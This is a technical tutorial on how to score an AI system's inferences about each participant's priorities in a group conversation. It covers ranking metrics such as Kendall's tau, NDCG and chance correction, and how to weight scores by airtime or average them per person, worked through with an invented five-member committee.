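# Scoring an AI's Inferences About Each Participant's Priorities in a Group Conversation

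## The task and what has to be recorded for each participant

An AI system that reads or joins a group conversation often has to infer what each person wants and which issues matter most to them. A meeting assistant needs this to write a fair summary, and a group chat facilitator needs it to notice that one member worries about the price while another worries about the date. Evaluators compare the system's answer for each person with that person's actual priorities, then combine the results into an overall score. The example of a small invented committee shows how combining the results can go wrong.

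The five members are planning an event and must settle four issues: Cost (C), Date (D), Place (P) and Topic (T). Each member ranks the issues from most to least important, so CDPT means Cost comes first and Topic last. Two AI systems read the meeting transcript and predict every member's ranking.

| Member | Share of the talk | True order | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | CDPT | CDPT | DCPT |
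| Ben | 30% | CDTP | CDPT | CTPD |
| Chen | 15% | CPDT | CDPT | CTPD |
| Dana | 10% | DCPT | CDPT | DTCP |
| Eli | 5% | TPDC | CDPT | TCPD |

System A infers the same order of priorities for every participant. That order is exactly right for Ana, who talks most, and exactly backwards for Eli, who talks least. System B gets nobody's order fully right and nobody's backwards. Which system looks better depends on how the evaluator combines the five participants' results into one score.

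Something similar happens with real data from public consultation platforms, where people vote on only a few of the many proposals and a model fills in the missing votes. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026) covers four consultations with nearly 90,000 participants and finds that models that predict individual votes accurately can still substantially distort the preferences of particular groups.

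### Terms and notation

A participant is a person or agent in the conversation whose priorities the AI must infer. The letter i stands for any one participant and n for the group size, so n = 5 in the committee. A participant's stakes are what they stand to gain or lose on the issues, which determines how much each issue matters to them. Their priority order ranks the issues from most to least important to them.

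An item is one scored prediction about one participant, for example that Place matters more than Cost to Eli. With m issues there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so four issues form six pairs. Predicting a complete order for each member therefore gives six items per member and thirty for the five-member committee. The score sᵢ measures how well the system did on participant i, on whatever scale the evaluator chooses. The airtime share aᵢ is the fraction of the conversation's words or speaking time that participant i produced. Ana's share is 0.40, and the five shares add up to 1.

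Quiet and dissenting participants will need particular attention. A quiet participant has a low airtime share. A dissenting participant has a priority order that differs strongly from the group's usual order, however much they speak. Eli is both quiet and dissenting. Dana is also quiet, with a 10% airtime share, but she isn't dissenting, because her order differs from Ana's only in putting Date before Cost.

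### Where the true answers come from

In a role-play or a simulation, the experimenter can assign each participant a priority order before the conversation starts, so the right answer is not in dispute. But a participant may not act on the assignment, leaving little trace in the transcript of the order the AI has to find. Simulated speakers are prone to this. In *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction*, Choi and Nixon (2026) had GPT-5.2 write conversations among three students and, in one condition, told it that two of them should not take up the third's ideas. In the resulting conversations, teammates often repeated those ideas or openly rejected them, and the measures meant to detect neglected ideas barely distinguished the three speakers. An evaluator who assigns priorities should check, at least on a sample, that a careful human reader can recover them from the transcript.

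Real participants can state their own priorities in private. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, put 879 people into groups of three and had each group discuss how to divide a donation among three charities. Each participant privately entered a split before and after the five-minute text discussion. A split of 50, 30 and 20 per cent gives a priority order and, unlike a ranking, also shows how strongly the person favours one charity over another.

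Private answers can be unreliable too. In this experiment, participants knew that groups in closer agreement would have more influence over how $7,200 of real money was split. After the discussion, they therefore had a reason to enter the division their group had converged on, even if they would have preferred a different one alone. People may also rank carelessly, or rank issues they had never compared before filling in the form.

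*When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) covers a related task, deciding when an AI should post a message in a group chat, and also uses the chat members' own answers as ground truth. Its dataset has 1,091 timing preferences for 384 candidate messages, close to three per message, and it keeps differing answers because a single agreed answer would discard valid ones. Priorities also belong to individual participants, so a group label cannot replace each person's own answer.

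When nobody has asked the participants about their priorities, annotators read the transcript and judge what each person wanted. *Can large language models interpret unstructured chat data on dynamic group decision-making* (Lim, Sato and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example. It uses 47 chats from LINE, a messaging service popular in Japan, in which groups of three to five friends chose a restaurant. The friends then had to eat there and prove it with photographs and transaction records. Specialists in travel behaviour labelled the chats, and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, then tried to extract the same information. The scores are F1 values, which fall when the model misses or invents labels and equal 1 for a perfect match.

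| What GPT-5 had to extract | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Who took part; which restaurants came up | 1.00 |
| Who first proposed each restaurant | 0.99 |
| The group's final choice | 0.95 |
| Each person's view of each restaurant | 0.82 |
| How strongly each person made suggestions | 0.67 |
| How agreeably each person responded to others | 0.41 |
| The reasons behind each person's views | 0.38 |

The reasons (food, location, schedule, price and so on) come closest to priorities, and they have the lowest scores in the table. GPT-5 identified where the group would eat far more reliably than what mattered to each diner. It did best on reasons that people tend to state outright, matching 71% of the labels for schedule constraints. That fell to 37% when someone backed a restaurant because the whole group could accept it.

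It is hard to say how much of the gap is GPT-5's error, because the labels come from specialists reading the chats. For the subjective labels, Lim and colleagues treat F1 as a measure of alignment with human judgment. If a friend typed "fine" about an Italian place while privately dreading it, and the annotator took the word at face value, a model that made the same mistake would be marked correct. Newer models may well score higher on these chats, but the score would still measure agreement with the annotators.

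The direction of the disagreements matters more here than their number. In an error analysis that concentrated on the weaker groups, GPT-5 classed as "agreeable" 96% of the responses that humans had labelled "moderate". Lim and colleagues call this an optimism bias. If the humans were right, it does the most harm to people whose reservations were mild or politely put.

A participant's private ranking is usually the best of the three sources for their priorities, provided they have no incentive to distort it. Assigned priorities suit controlled tests. Annotators are most useful for marking where in the transcript a person revealed a preference, which the ranking does not record.

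### Changed minds, indifference and misattributed remarks

People change their minds in meetings, so a system that correctly reports a participant's new first priority will be marked wrong if it is scored against a ranking taken before the discussion. The evaluator has to decide which moment the question refers to, tell the system, and preferably collect rankings both before and after the discussion, as Parisi and colleagues did.

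An AI that takes part in the conversation makes this harder because it can shift the preferences it will later have to infer, so only the ranking from before the discussion is free of its influence. In the charity experiment, participants whose AI facilitator followed a list of discussion principles ended up giving the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less than participants with no facilitator. Agreement within groups did not change measurably, so measuring consensus alone would have missed the shift. Parisi and colleagues trace part of such shifts to facilitators restating one member's unusual proposal, which the others then anchored on.

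A participant may not care about some issues at all. If the form requires a complete ranking, the participant has to rank those issues too, and the AI gains or loses points on items with no right answer. Participants should be able to declare ties and to mark an issue as unimportant. The AI needs the same options because it can mistake indifference for an opinion. In the restaurant chats, GPT-5 classed 9.7% of neutral views as positive, while it classed 3.5% of positive views as neutral.

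Empty answers can also inflate a score. For most pairings of a person and a restaurant in the chats, the person may have given no reason, so a model that always answers "none" would score well. Lim and colleagues therefore scored reasons only where the human labels contained at least one. Priorities need the same precaution, so items on which the participant is indifferent should be recorded and marked but left out of the main score.

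The record also has to show who said what. In *GroupMemBench*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested memory systems, which store facts from a long conversation so that a language model can answer questions later. They generated workplace group chats in four industries and asked questions whose correct answer can depend on the person asking. The best system answered 46.0% of questions correctly on average. On questions about decisions and facts that had changed, no system did better than 27.1%. Plain keyword search over the raw messages reached 43.2% overall and beat four of the five memory systems.

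Yang and colleagues blame the way these systems store what they read. Most were designed for one user, so they extract self-contained facts, lose track of whose facts they are, and overwrite an older statement when a newer one conflicts with it. In the committee, Dana's remark that the date matters most would replace Eli's remark that the topic does, even though each is true of the person who made it. Words that mean different things to different people also cause trouble. In a technology firm, "token" can mean a piece of text to one colleague and a login credential to another, and in the committee, "cost" could mean the ticket price to Ana and the committee's budget to Ben. The best system scored 37.7% on questions of this kind.

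The benchmark includes only questions that a competent retrieval system had already failed, so ordinary chats should produce fewer errors than the absolute figures suggest. The comparison with keyword search is more reliable, and newer work has not overturned it. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAKERMEM-R1*, built a memory system organized around speakers that scored 47.9% on the same benchmark, against 44.6% for keyword search with the same language model. With a different language model, keyword search scored higher, 46.2% to 42.7%.

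Zheng and colleagues' system makes a distinction that is more useful to an evaluator, between the source of a statement and its owner. If Ana says "Eli only cares about the topic", Ana is the source and Eli is the owner. Her remark is weaker evidence about Eli than his own words, but it may be the only evidence there is. In recorded speech, transcription software can also introduce errors earlier by assigning a line to the wrong voice. An evaluator can find out how often that happens by correcting the speaker labels by hand on a few transcripts.

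### How unequal talk usually is

The committee's airtime shares may look contrived, but real groups are often just as lopsided. A common yardstick is the Gini index, better known from statistics on income, which is 0 when everyone contributes equally and 1 when one person does all the talking. If rᵢ is a participant's rank by airtime, with 1 for the person who talks most, then

G = (n + 1)/(n − 1) − 2/(n − 1) × Σ rᵢaᵢ

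For the committee, the sum is 1 × 0.40 + 2 × 0.30 + 3 × 0.15 + 4 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.05 = 2.10, so G = 1.5 − 0.5 × 2.10 = 0.45.

Showers, Tindall and Davies (2015), in *Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face*, applied this index to a large American experiment in which members of the public discussed health care. Based on word counts, the average Gini index ranged from 0.35 in two-hour face-to-face sessions to 0.45 in citizens' panels of 20 to 28 people that met for two and a half days. Live online voice discussions among 5 to 12 people averaged 0.44. An optional online forum was far more unequal, at 0.70, largely because many people never posted. The committee's index is therefore at the upper end of the range for moderated live discussion.

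Individual groups vary widely around such averages. Archibeque, Genz and colleagues (2017), in *Quantitative Measures of Equity in Small Groups*, timed two groups of four students, chosen because one seemed fair and the other did not. The students spoke for 35, 24, 15 and 10% of the session in the first group and 38, 12, 5 and 4% in the second, with instructors and silence accounting for the rest. Among the students alone, those shares give Gini indices of 0.33 and 0.62. Bales and colleagues found the same general shape in a 1951 study of groups of up to seven, described in The Economics Network's *Participation Levels*. Contributions fell in a constant pattern from the most to the least vocal member.

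It is less clear whether talk is more unequal in larger groups. In the health care discussions, the Gini index rose with group size in two of the face-to-face formats and stayed flat or fell slightly in the other formats. Rose, Diamond and Powers argue in *Inequality in talk and group size effects* that researchers have paid too little attention to how to measure inequality when group size varies, so comparisons between a group of four and a group of twelve should be made carefully.

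The same people also tend to be quiet from one conversation to the next. Showers and colleagues found that those who posted in the online forum also spoke more in the face-to-face sessions. Zhang, Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2025) found in *Time is On My Side* that speakers in two-person video chats shared talk-time in similar ways across conversations, and that age and gender partly explained this. In the health care experiment, participants with more education tended to speak more, and in some formats Black participants contributed fewer words. The correlations were small, mostly below 0.2. Still, a system that misreads quiet participants will tend to misread the same people repeatedly, and they are not a random sample of the group.

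All of these figures depend on whether one counts turns or words. Choi and Nixon measured chat teams both ways, on an index that again runs from 0 to 1. Teams of three humans scored 0.28 by turns and 0.39 by words. When an AI replaced one human, the scores were 0.20 by turns and 0.64 by words. The AI took turns about as often as its human teammates but wrote nearly four times as much.

Counting turns is the weakest way to measure each participant's share of airtime, because a turn can be a speech or a "yeah". Zhang and colleagues point out that it is often unclear whether an utterance is an interruption, a murmur of attention or a real change of speaker. Counting words suits text chats and any AI that has only a transcript. Timing speech in seconds suits recordings but requires rules about silence. Archibeque and colleagues counted any pause under 0.3 seconds as talking, and a longer one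 only if the speaker was mid-sentence and nobody cut in.

If an AI takes part, the total used to calculate each human's share of the conversation should exclude the AI's words. In one condition of the charity experiment, the AI facilitator wrote 539 words per discussion and the three humans together wrote 116. If the facilitator's words were counted, the humans' combined share would be only 18%, and all three would look quiet.

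### The record to keep

The evaluator needs one row for every participant in every conversation.

| Field | What to store |
|---|---|
| Conversation and participant | An identifier for each |
| Truth | The priority order with any ties or indifference, its source, and the moment it refers to |
| Prediction | The order the system gave for this participant, including any refusal to answer |
| Confidence | The probability the system attached to each item |
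| Airtime | Words, and seconds if the conversation was spoken |
| Preference statements | How often the participant revealed how much an issue matters to them, with other people's reports about them in a separate count |

People and conversations need separate identifiers because the same person can take part in more than one conversation. The dataset in *When Should AI Chime In?* has 89 participants but 96 group memberships. The system should output its confidence together with its prediction, before it receives any true answer.

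Preference statements should be counted separately from airtime, which is a poor guide to how much a person disclosed. Ana may spend most of her 40% on room bookings, while Eli says in one sentence that he will not come unless the topic changes. Short chats can provide very little evidence about anyone. In the charity experiment, groups without a facilitator exchanged about 134 words in five minutes, or 45 per person, so a member who wrote a third of the average gave the AI only 15 words. A participant who made no preference statements still gets a row. Unless others spoke about that person, the system's prediction can only be a guess, and the zero in the last column lets an evaluator see that.

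## Scoring one participant's ranking of the issues

Each row of the record holds a true priority order and a predicted one, which the evaluator has to reduce to a single number, sᵢ. Common scores penalize the same mistake by different amounts, and one of them gives a completely reversed order a number that looks decent.

### Exact match and top-1 accuracy

Exact match is 1 if the whole predicted order is right and 0 otherwise. With m issues there are m! = m × (m − 1) × … × 1 possible orders, so a random guess succeeds with probability 1/m!, or 1 in 6 for three issues and 1 in 24 for four. Exact match does not measure how far a wrong order is from the right one. System A scores 0 both for Ben, whose two least important issues it swapped, and for Eli, whose order it reversed.

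Top-1 accuracy is 1 if the predicted first issue is right and 0 otherwise, with a chance level of 1/m. It ignores everything below first place. System B scores 1 for Eli because it ranks Topic first, even though it ranks Cost, his least important issue, second. Top-1 accuracy may be enough for a facilitator who only has time to protect one concern per person. A person's least important issue can matter too, because it is usually the one they will give up most readily. *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (2024) therefore asks language models for a negotiating partner's lowest priority as well as the highest.

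### Counting pairs

Most of the other rank scores give partial credit. Let c be the number of issue pairs the system puts in the right order for a participant, w the number it puts in the wrong order, and N = m(m − 1)/2 the total number of pairs.

Pairwise accuracy = c/N

Kendall's tau = (c − w)/N

Pairwise accuracy runs from 0 to 1, and random guessing averages 0.5. *BEDA* (2025), which tests whether an AI negotiator can estimate what its partner wants, uses pairwise accuracy to score three-issue orders. Tau runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one, and random guessing averages 0. Without ties, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so the two carry the same information. Tau makes it easier to see whether a score is above chance, while "five pairs out of six" is easier to explain to someone outside the field.

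Both weight every pair of issues equally. They penalize swapping a person's first two issues as much as swapping the last two, and a pair the person barely distinguishes counts as much as one whose order they feel strongly about.

Spearman's rho works from positions. If d is the difference between an issue's true and predicted rank, then

rho = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

Rho has the same range and chance level as tau, but it squares the differences in rank, so one badly misplaced issue lowers the score more than several slightly misplaced ones. Suppose the true order is CDPT. The prediction DCTP swaps two adjacent pairs, while CPTD moves Date from second place to last. Both predictions put four of the six pairs in the right order, so tau is 1/3 for both, but rho is 0.6 for DCTP and 0.4 for CPTD. Like tau, rho doesn't measure how strongly the person feels about each issue.

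On the committee, the scores come out as follows.

| Member | System | Exact match | Top-1 | Pairs right | Tau | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | 1 | 1 | 6 of 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Ana | B | 0 | 0 | 5 of 6 | 2/3 | 0.8 |
| Ben | A | 0 | 1 | 5 of 6 | 2/3 | 0.8 |
| Ben | B | 0 | 1 | 4 of 6 | 1/3 | 0.4 |
| Chen | A | 0 | 1 | 5 of 6 | 2/3 | 0.8 |
| Chen | B | 0 | 1 | 4 of 6 | 1/3 | 0.4 |
| Dana | A | 0 | 0 | 5 of 6 | 2/3 | 0.8 |
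| Dana | B | 0 | 1 | 4 of 6 | 1/3 | 0.4 |
| Eli | A | 0 | 0 | 0 of 6 | −1 | −1 |
| Eli | B | 0 | 1 | 4 of 6 | 1/3 | 0.4 |

In Dana's two rows, System A has the higher tau, but only System B identifies her first priority. Which system is better for Dana depends on whether the user needs her whole ranking or only her main concern.

Rho adds no information beyond tau in this table, because with three issues each value of tau corresponds to exactly one value of rho.

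### Few issues allow few scores

A small set of issues makes any one person's score coarse, and makes a good score easy to get by luck.

| Issues | Possible orders | Pairs | Possible tau values | Chance that a random order gets tau of 0.6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 16.7% |
| 4 | 24 | 6 | 7 | 16.7% |
| 5 | 120 | 10 | 11 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 720 | 15 | 16 | 6.8% |

With three issues, tau can only be 1, 1/3, −1/3 or −1, and half of all random guesses get 1/3 or better. System B's tau of 1/3 for Eli, on four issues, is not much more informative, because 9 of the 24 possible orders score at least as high. Eli's row alone gives little reason to think that System B inferred anything about him beyond his interest in the topic. An evaluator can add issues to get a finer score, but ten issues form 45 pairs, and participants are unlikely to have a considered view on all of them.

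These chance levels assume that every order is equally likely. In a real group, some orders are more common, so a system that predicts the usual order for everyone, as System A does, can score above chance without learning anything about individuals.

### Ties

When a participant or the AI declares a tie, the formulas need adjusting. The standard adjustment is tau-b:

tau-b = (c − w) / √((N − t)(N − p))

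Here t is the number of pairs tied in the true order and p is the number tied in the prediction. Suppose Ben had said that Topic and Place matter equally to him. System A's prediction, CDPT, then orders the other five pairs correctly, and tau-b is 5/√(5 × 6) = 0.91. The score is below 1 because the system ranked two issues that Ben had tied. This penalty is fair if Ben considered the tie, but less fair if he just left two boxes at the same setting.

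Predicted ties cause more trouble, because tau-b can reward a system for leaving issues tied. If a system correctly ranks Cost first for Ana and ties the other three issues, it gets three pairs right and none wrong, and tau-b is 3/√(6 × 3) = 0.71. A complete order with five of the six pairs right gets 0.67. If the system had put the three remaining issues in random order, its tau would have averaged 0.5. An evaluator can remove the reward by counting each predicted tie as half a correct pair, which gives 4.5 of 6, the equivalent of a tau of 0.5. This also avoids the problem that tau-b is undefined when either order ties all the issues. For Spearman's rho, tied issues share the average of their ranks. The short formula above then no longer holds exactly, so the evaluator should compute an ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.

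Software can also break ties without anyone noticing. *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol* (2026) shows the effect for recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. In its example, one right item and 30 wrong ones all have the same predicted score. A stable sort leaves tied items in their input order, so if the right item comes first in the input, it stays first and the system scores a perfect 1 on two standard measures. Under random tie-breaking, the same predictions average 0.32 on one measure and 0.15 on the other.

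System A's prediction, CDPT, happens to list the committee's issues in alphabetical order. If another system rated all four issues as equally important for every member, a stable sort of an alphabetical list would turn its ties into the same ranking. That system would get a tau of 1 for Ana and −1 for Eli, even though it ranked no issue above another for either of them. The evaluator should store predicted ties as ties and average tau over the ways of breaking them.

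### Accuracy on the campsite negotiations

The best-documented test of this kind of inference uses CaSiNo, a collection of 1,030 written negotiations in which two people play campsite neighbours and divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. The experimenters randomly assigned each negotiator a priority order. Each package of the most important item was worth 5 points, the next 4 and the last 3. Every order is therefore equally likely, so a random guess has a 1 in 6 chance of getting the whole order right and a 1 in 3 chance of getting the top issue right.

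Chawla, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Opponent Modeling in Negotiation Dialogues by Related Data Adaptation*, trained language models to predict how one negotiator ranked the issues from the dialogue so far. After five utterances by that negotiator, their best model, built on the small language model RoBERTa, got the whole ranking right in 63.57% of cases and the top issue right in 82.76%.

A negotiator needs to know the partner's priorities earlier than that, so Chawla and colleagues also report a k-penalty version of the score, which gives more weight to early guesses. It is a weighted average of the model's accuracy after each of the partner's first five utterances. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (Cui and Lin, 2026) gives the weights, in order, as 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15. With these weights, the model has seen about 2.3 utterances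 on average when it is scored.

| Model | Exact match, early-weighted | Top-1, early-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 16.59% | 33.99% |
| Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, prompted (Cui and Lin) | 37.30% | 62.99% |
| RoBERTa model, trained for the task (Chawla and colleagues) | 48.72% | 70.03% |
| Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, trained for the task (Cui and Lin) | 53.84% | 76.21% |

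Cui and Lin tested the prompted model on a smaller set of 150 dialogues and from one negotiator's side only, so its distance from the others is approximate. Both Llama models date from 2024, and the table should not be taken as a measure of what the best current systems can do. (The main system in Cui and Lin's work is yet another model, which states a probability for each of the six orders and so needs a score for confidence as well.)

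With three issues, a model that gets the first one right has only two left to order, and a coin toss would order them correctly half the time. Dividing exact match by top-1 accuracy shows how often each model ordered those two correctly after getting the first right: 59% for the prompted Llama, 70% for the 2022 RoBERTa model and 71% for the trained Llama. The trained Llama's five-point lead over RoBERTa in exact match therefore comes almost entirely from finding the top priority more often. The prompted Llama found many people's top priority but did only a little better than a coin toss at ordering the other two issues.

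Nobody could score 100% on this task. An expert who co-wrote the 2022 study read 100 of the dialogues and guessed the negotiators' priority orders. After five utterances, she got 75% exactly right, compared with 66% for the best model on the same dialogues. When unsure, she could list several orders, and a random draw decided which one counted. Some negotiators had spent their early messages on small talk, and others had talked only about the thing they wanted most. Where the expert did better than the model, people had often hinted at a preference in a long reply or given away something they valued out of sympathy for the other negotiator. One expert and 100 dialogues allow only a rough comparison, but they show that part of the shortfall comes from missing evidence, which no model could make up for.

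Humans led by much more in *NegotiationToM* (2024), which also counts an answer as correct only if the high, medium and low preferences are all right. A 2023 version of GPT-4 was the best model tested at inferring what negotiators wanted, and it scored 27.85 percentage points below humans.

The 2022 model got 68.75% of orders exactly right when the two negotiators' priorities were similar and 60.31% when they differed more. Chawla and colleagues had expected this, because people who want the same things compete for them and so say more about what they need.

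The early-weighted score is hard to use for group conversations because it requires everyone to speak at least five times. Eli, with 5% of the talk, may speak only twice. An evaluator could score predictions at fixed points in the whole conversation, such as after each fifth of the meeting, though some predictions will be about people who have not yet spoken. Or the evaluator could count each participant's own utterances and stop at their last one, which gives each person a separate weighting. Cui and Lin had a mild form of this problem with a second set of negotiations, which had shorter dialogues, so they shortened the window to the first three utterances. Scores from windows of different lengths should not be compared.

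### NDCG and its hidden floor

Chawla and colleagues report a further score, normalized discounted cumulative gain or NDCG, which comes from the evaluation of search engines. It is meant to make mistakes near the top of an order cost more than mistakes near the bottom. Each issue has a gain, which says how much it is worth to the participant. The evaluator takes the issues in the predicted order, divides the gain at position j by log₂(j + 1), and adds up the results to get the discounted cumulative gain, or DCG. Then

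NDCG = DCG of the predicted order / DCG of the true order

The divisors for the first four positions are 1, 1.58, 2 and 2.32. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect the score because it cancels in the division, as *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (2013) notes. The choice of gains does affect it. It also matters that a perfect order scores 1 but a reversed order does not score 0.

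Suppose the gains for the committee's issues are 4, 3, 2 and 1, from most to least important. System A's reversed order for Eli scores 0.75, while a random order averages 0.87. Someone who saw only the 0.75 might think the system had understood Eli fairly well.

NDCG penalizes mistakes near the top of the ranking more heavily, as intended. System A gets one pair wrong for each of Ben, Chen and Dana, so its tau is 2/3 for all three. Its NDCG is 0.991 for Ben, where it swapped the last two issues, 0.982 for Chen, where it swapped the middle two, and 0.950 for Dana, where it swapped the first two. System B gets two pairs wrong for Ben but ranks the right issue first, and its NDCG of 0.963 is higher than System A's for Dana. The differences are small, since all four scores fall between 0.95 and 1.

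The range of possible NDCG scores is even narrower in the campsite task. With gains of 5, 4 and 3, the DCG is 9.02 for the true order and 8.02 for the reversed one, so NDCG cannot fall below 0.889, and random guessing averages 0.945. Yet Chawla and colleagues report 48.49 out of 100 for random guessing after five utterances, and 49.76 on the early-weighted version. Cui and Lin's scores of 70.94 for the prompted Llama and 80.88 for the trained one are also below the plain formula's minimum of 88.9.

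The 2022 paper says only that NDCG was "scaled to 0-100", and neither its text nor its appendix explains how. The appendix names the software library scikit-learn as the source of the evaluation measures. According to its documentation, scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.ndcg_score* divides by the best possible score but does not adjust for the worst. Multiplying its output by 100 would put random guessing at about 94. A different choice of gains cannot explain the gap either, because with three issues and the usual discount, random guessing averages at least (1 + 0.63 + 0.5)/3 = 0.71 for any nonnegative gains.

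The researchers most likely rescaled NDCG so that the worst order gets 0 and the best gets 100. Random guessing would then average exactly 50, which is close to both reported values. The other results also fit this explanation. Given the best 2022 model's exact match and top-1 accuracy after five utterances, its rescaled NDCG must be between 80 and 91, and the paper reports 87.55.

A researcher could easily compare new results with these figures on the wrong scale. On the plain scale, 87.55 corresponds to 0.986. Random guesses scored with the standard function would get about 94.5 out of 100 and seem to beat the best trained model. Chawla and colleagues released their code, so the safe course is to score a random guesser with it first and check whether the result is near 50 or near 94.

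Karmaker and Feng (2022) describe the same problem for search engines in *Joint Upper & Lower Bound Normalization for IR Evaluation*. When most of the candidate documents are highly relevant, even a random ranking scores very well. The researchers corrected the scores of eight ranking methods for this, and some differences between methods lost statistical significance while others gained it. Their version of the NDCG formula also replaces each gain R with 2ᴿ − 1. This would turn the campsite gains of 5, 4 and 3 into 31, 15 and 7 and lower the random average from 0.945 to 0.856, so an NDCG score is hard to interpret unless the gains are reported with it.

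A correction for chance is more useful than a stretch from worst to best, because it shows at once whether a system beats guessing. De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AssayBench*, use one to compare rankings of genes across nearly 2,000 experiments of unequal difficulty:

Adjusted NDCG = (NDCG − random average) / (1 − random average)

A random ranking scores 0 on average and a perfect one scores 1. On this scale, the best 2022 model's result after five utterances is 0.75. The same formula converts that model's other scores, so its top-1 accuracy of 82.76% (chance is 33.3%) becomes 0.74 and its exact match of 63.57% (chance is 16.7%) becomes 0.56.

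The correction is especially important when the gains come from each participant's own weights, because the floor then differs from person to person. If someone divides 100 points among three issues as 35, 33 and 32, the worst possible order still scores 0.98. If they divide them as 80, 15 and 5, it scores 0.59. Without the correction, a system would seem to do best on people who weight the issues almost equally.

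### Errors in numerical weights

Weights allow the evaluator to score the strength of a priority directly. If the true and predicted weights each add up to 100, half the sum of their absolute differences is the number of points the system put on the wrong issues, which ranges from 0 to 100. This score has no fixed chance level, so the evaluator needs a simple baseline, such as a system that gives every issue the same weight.

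This error and tau can point in opposite directions.

| True weights | Predicted weights | Tau | Points on the wrong issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35, 33, 32 | 32, 33, 35 | −1 | 3 |
| 80, 15, 5 | 40, 35, 25 | 1 | 40 |

In the first row, the system reversed an order that the person hardly cared about. In the second, the system got the order right but mistook someone with one overriding concern for someone with three moderate ones. A facilitator who relied on that prediction might propose a compromise the person would never accept.

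*Mind or Message?* (2026) reports several kinds of score for the same AI negotiators. The agents named their partner's top priority correctly 51.2% of the time, where chance was 20%, which gives a chance-corrected score of 0.39. The Kendall correlation for the whole priority order was 0.491. Their estimates of the partner's reservation value, the worst deal the partner would still accept, were off by 22.9 points on a 100-point scale. The agents were clearly better than chance at ranking priorities, but according to the study, their error on the reservation value was large enough that an agent would routinely misjudge whether a deal was possible. Agents that had taken part in the negotiation did no better than agents that had only read the transcript.

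Researchers often count a numerical prediction as correct if it is close enough. Do, Yoon and Jung (2026), in *MIND*, had groups of two to four simulated travellers plan a trip together. Each traveller had a willingness score for every preference, showing how strongly they held it, and tried to infer the other travellers' scores from the way they wrote. The 90.2% accuracy reported in the abstract is the share of inferences within 2 points of the true value, on a scale of only 1 to 10, and 67.7% were within 1 point. Over 359 inferences, the average error was 1.27 points, and the correlation between inferred and true values was 0.69, so the inferences account for a little under half of the variation in willingness.

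A margin of 2 points either way covers up to half of this scale. If true values were spread evenly from 1 to 10, a random guess would fall within 2 points 44% of the time, and a system that always answered 5 would do so 50% of the time. The true values in this study were probably less spread out. Do and colleagues defined the preferences in dispute as those with a willingness of 6 to 8, and built each group around at least three such conflicts. For those preferences, a system that always answered 7 would be within 1 point every time, with an average error of 0.67 if the three values were equally common. The published negotiations also include values such as 2, 4, 5 and 10, so always answering 7 would sometimes miss by more than 2 points. The accuracy table doesn't include a constant guess for comparison, so the 90.2% is hard to interpret.

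The margin can also hide reversed priorities. If a traveller's willingness is 8 for a quiet hotel and 6 for a cheap one, and the system infers 6 and 8, both inferences count as correct. In one published negotiation, a traveller's willingness was 5, which the instructions classed as flexible, but both of the others inferred about 7, which meant a firm preference. Those inferences are within the margin, although a firm preference would call for a different response than a flexible one.

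The correlation does not depend on a margin, but it does not detect constant error. A system that placed everyone exactly 2 points too high would have a correlation of 1. The task was also easier than reading real people. The simulated travellers had instructions to sound strict, firm, warm or neutral according to their willingness, and the inferring agents had a guide that linked words such as "must" and "essential" to scores of 9 and 10. Real participants do not follow a shared code, and someone like Eli may state a deal-breaker in a mild tone.

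### Which score to use

The choice depends on how many issues there are, whether the data contain ties, and whether the participants gave weights.

| Data | Main score | Report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Two issues | Pairwise accuracy | Nothing, since exact match and top-1 accuracy are then identical to it |
| Three issues, no ties | Exact match | Top-1 accuracy |
| Four to about seven issues, no ties | Kendall's tau | Top-1 accuracy |
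| More issues, of which only the first few matter | NDCG corrected for chance | The gains used, and tau |
| Ties in the true order | Pairwise accuracy on the untied pairs, with a predicted tie as half a correct pair | How many of the true ties the system found |
| Numerical weights | Points on the wrong issues, or average error | Tau, and the error of a constant guess |

The boundary at seven issues is a judgment, and an evaluator with eight issues and patient participants can reasonably stay with tau. Tau-b is a good choice when a declared tie is as meaningful as a declared preference and the system must give a complete answer. Tolerance margins are best avoided. If an audience needs one, it should be narrower than the differences that would change what the AI does, and the evaluator should report how often a constant guess falls within it. The committee has four issues, no ties and no weights,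 so tau is the right score for its members, with top-1 accuracy reported beside it to catch cases like Dana's.

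## Averaging over participants: by airtime, by item, by person or by conversation

The evaluator now has five scores for each system, one per committee member, and needs a single figure to compare the systems. There are several ways to average the scores, and for this committee the choice changes which system comes out ahead.

### Three averages of the same scores

Let Nᵢ be the number of items about participant i and cᵢ the number the system got right, so that sᵢ = cᵢ/Nᵢ. Then

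Pooled accuracy = Σcᵢ / ΣNᵢ

Airtime-weighted accuracy = Σaᵢsᵢ

Macro average = (1/n) × Σsᵢ

Pooled (micro-averaged) accuracy is the chance that the system got a randomly chosen item right. The macro average is that chance when one picks a participant at random and then one of that person's items at random. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, interprets the equivalent average over classes the same way. The airtime-weighted average is the chance when one picks a random word from the transcript and then a random item about whoever said it.

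For System A, pairwise accuracy weighted by airtime is 0.40 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.833 + 0.15 × 0.833 + 0.10 × 0.833 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.858. The other averages follow in the same way.

| Score | Average | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | By airtime | 0.858 | 0.733 |
| Pairwise accuracy | By person (macro) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Pairwise accuracy | Pooled over 30 items | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Top-1 accuracy | By airtime | 0.85 | 0.60 |
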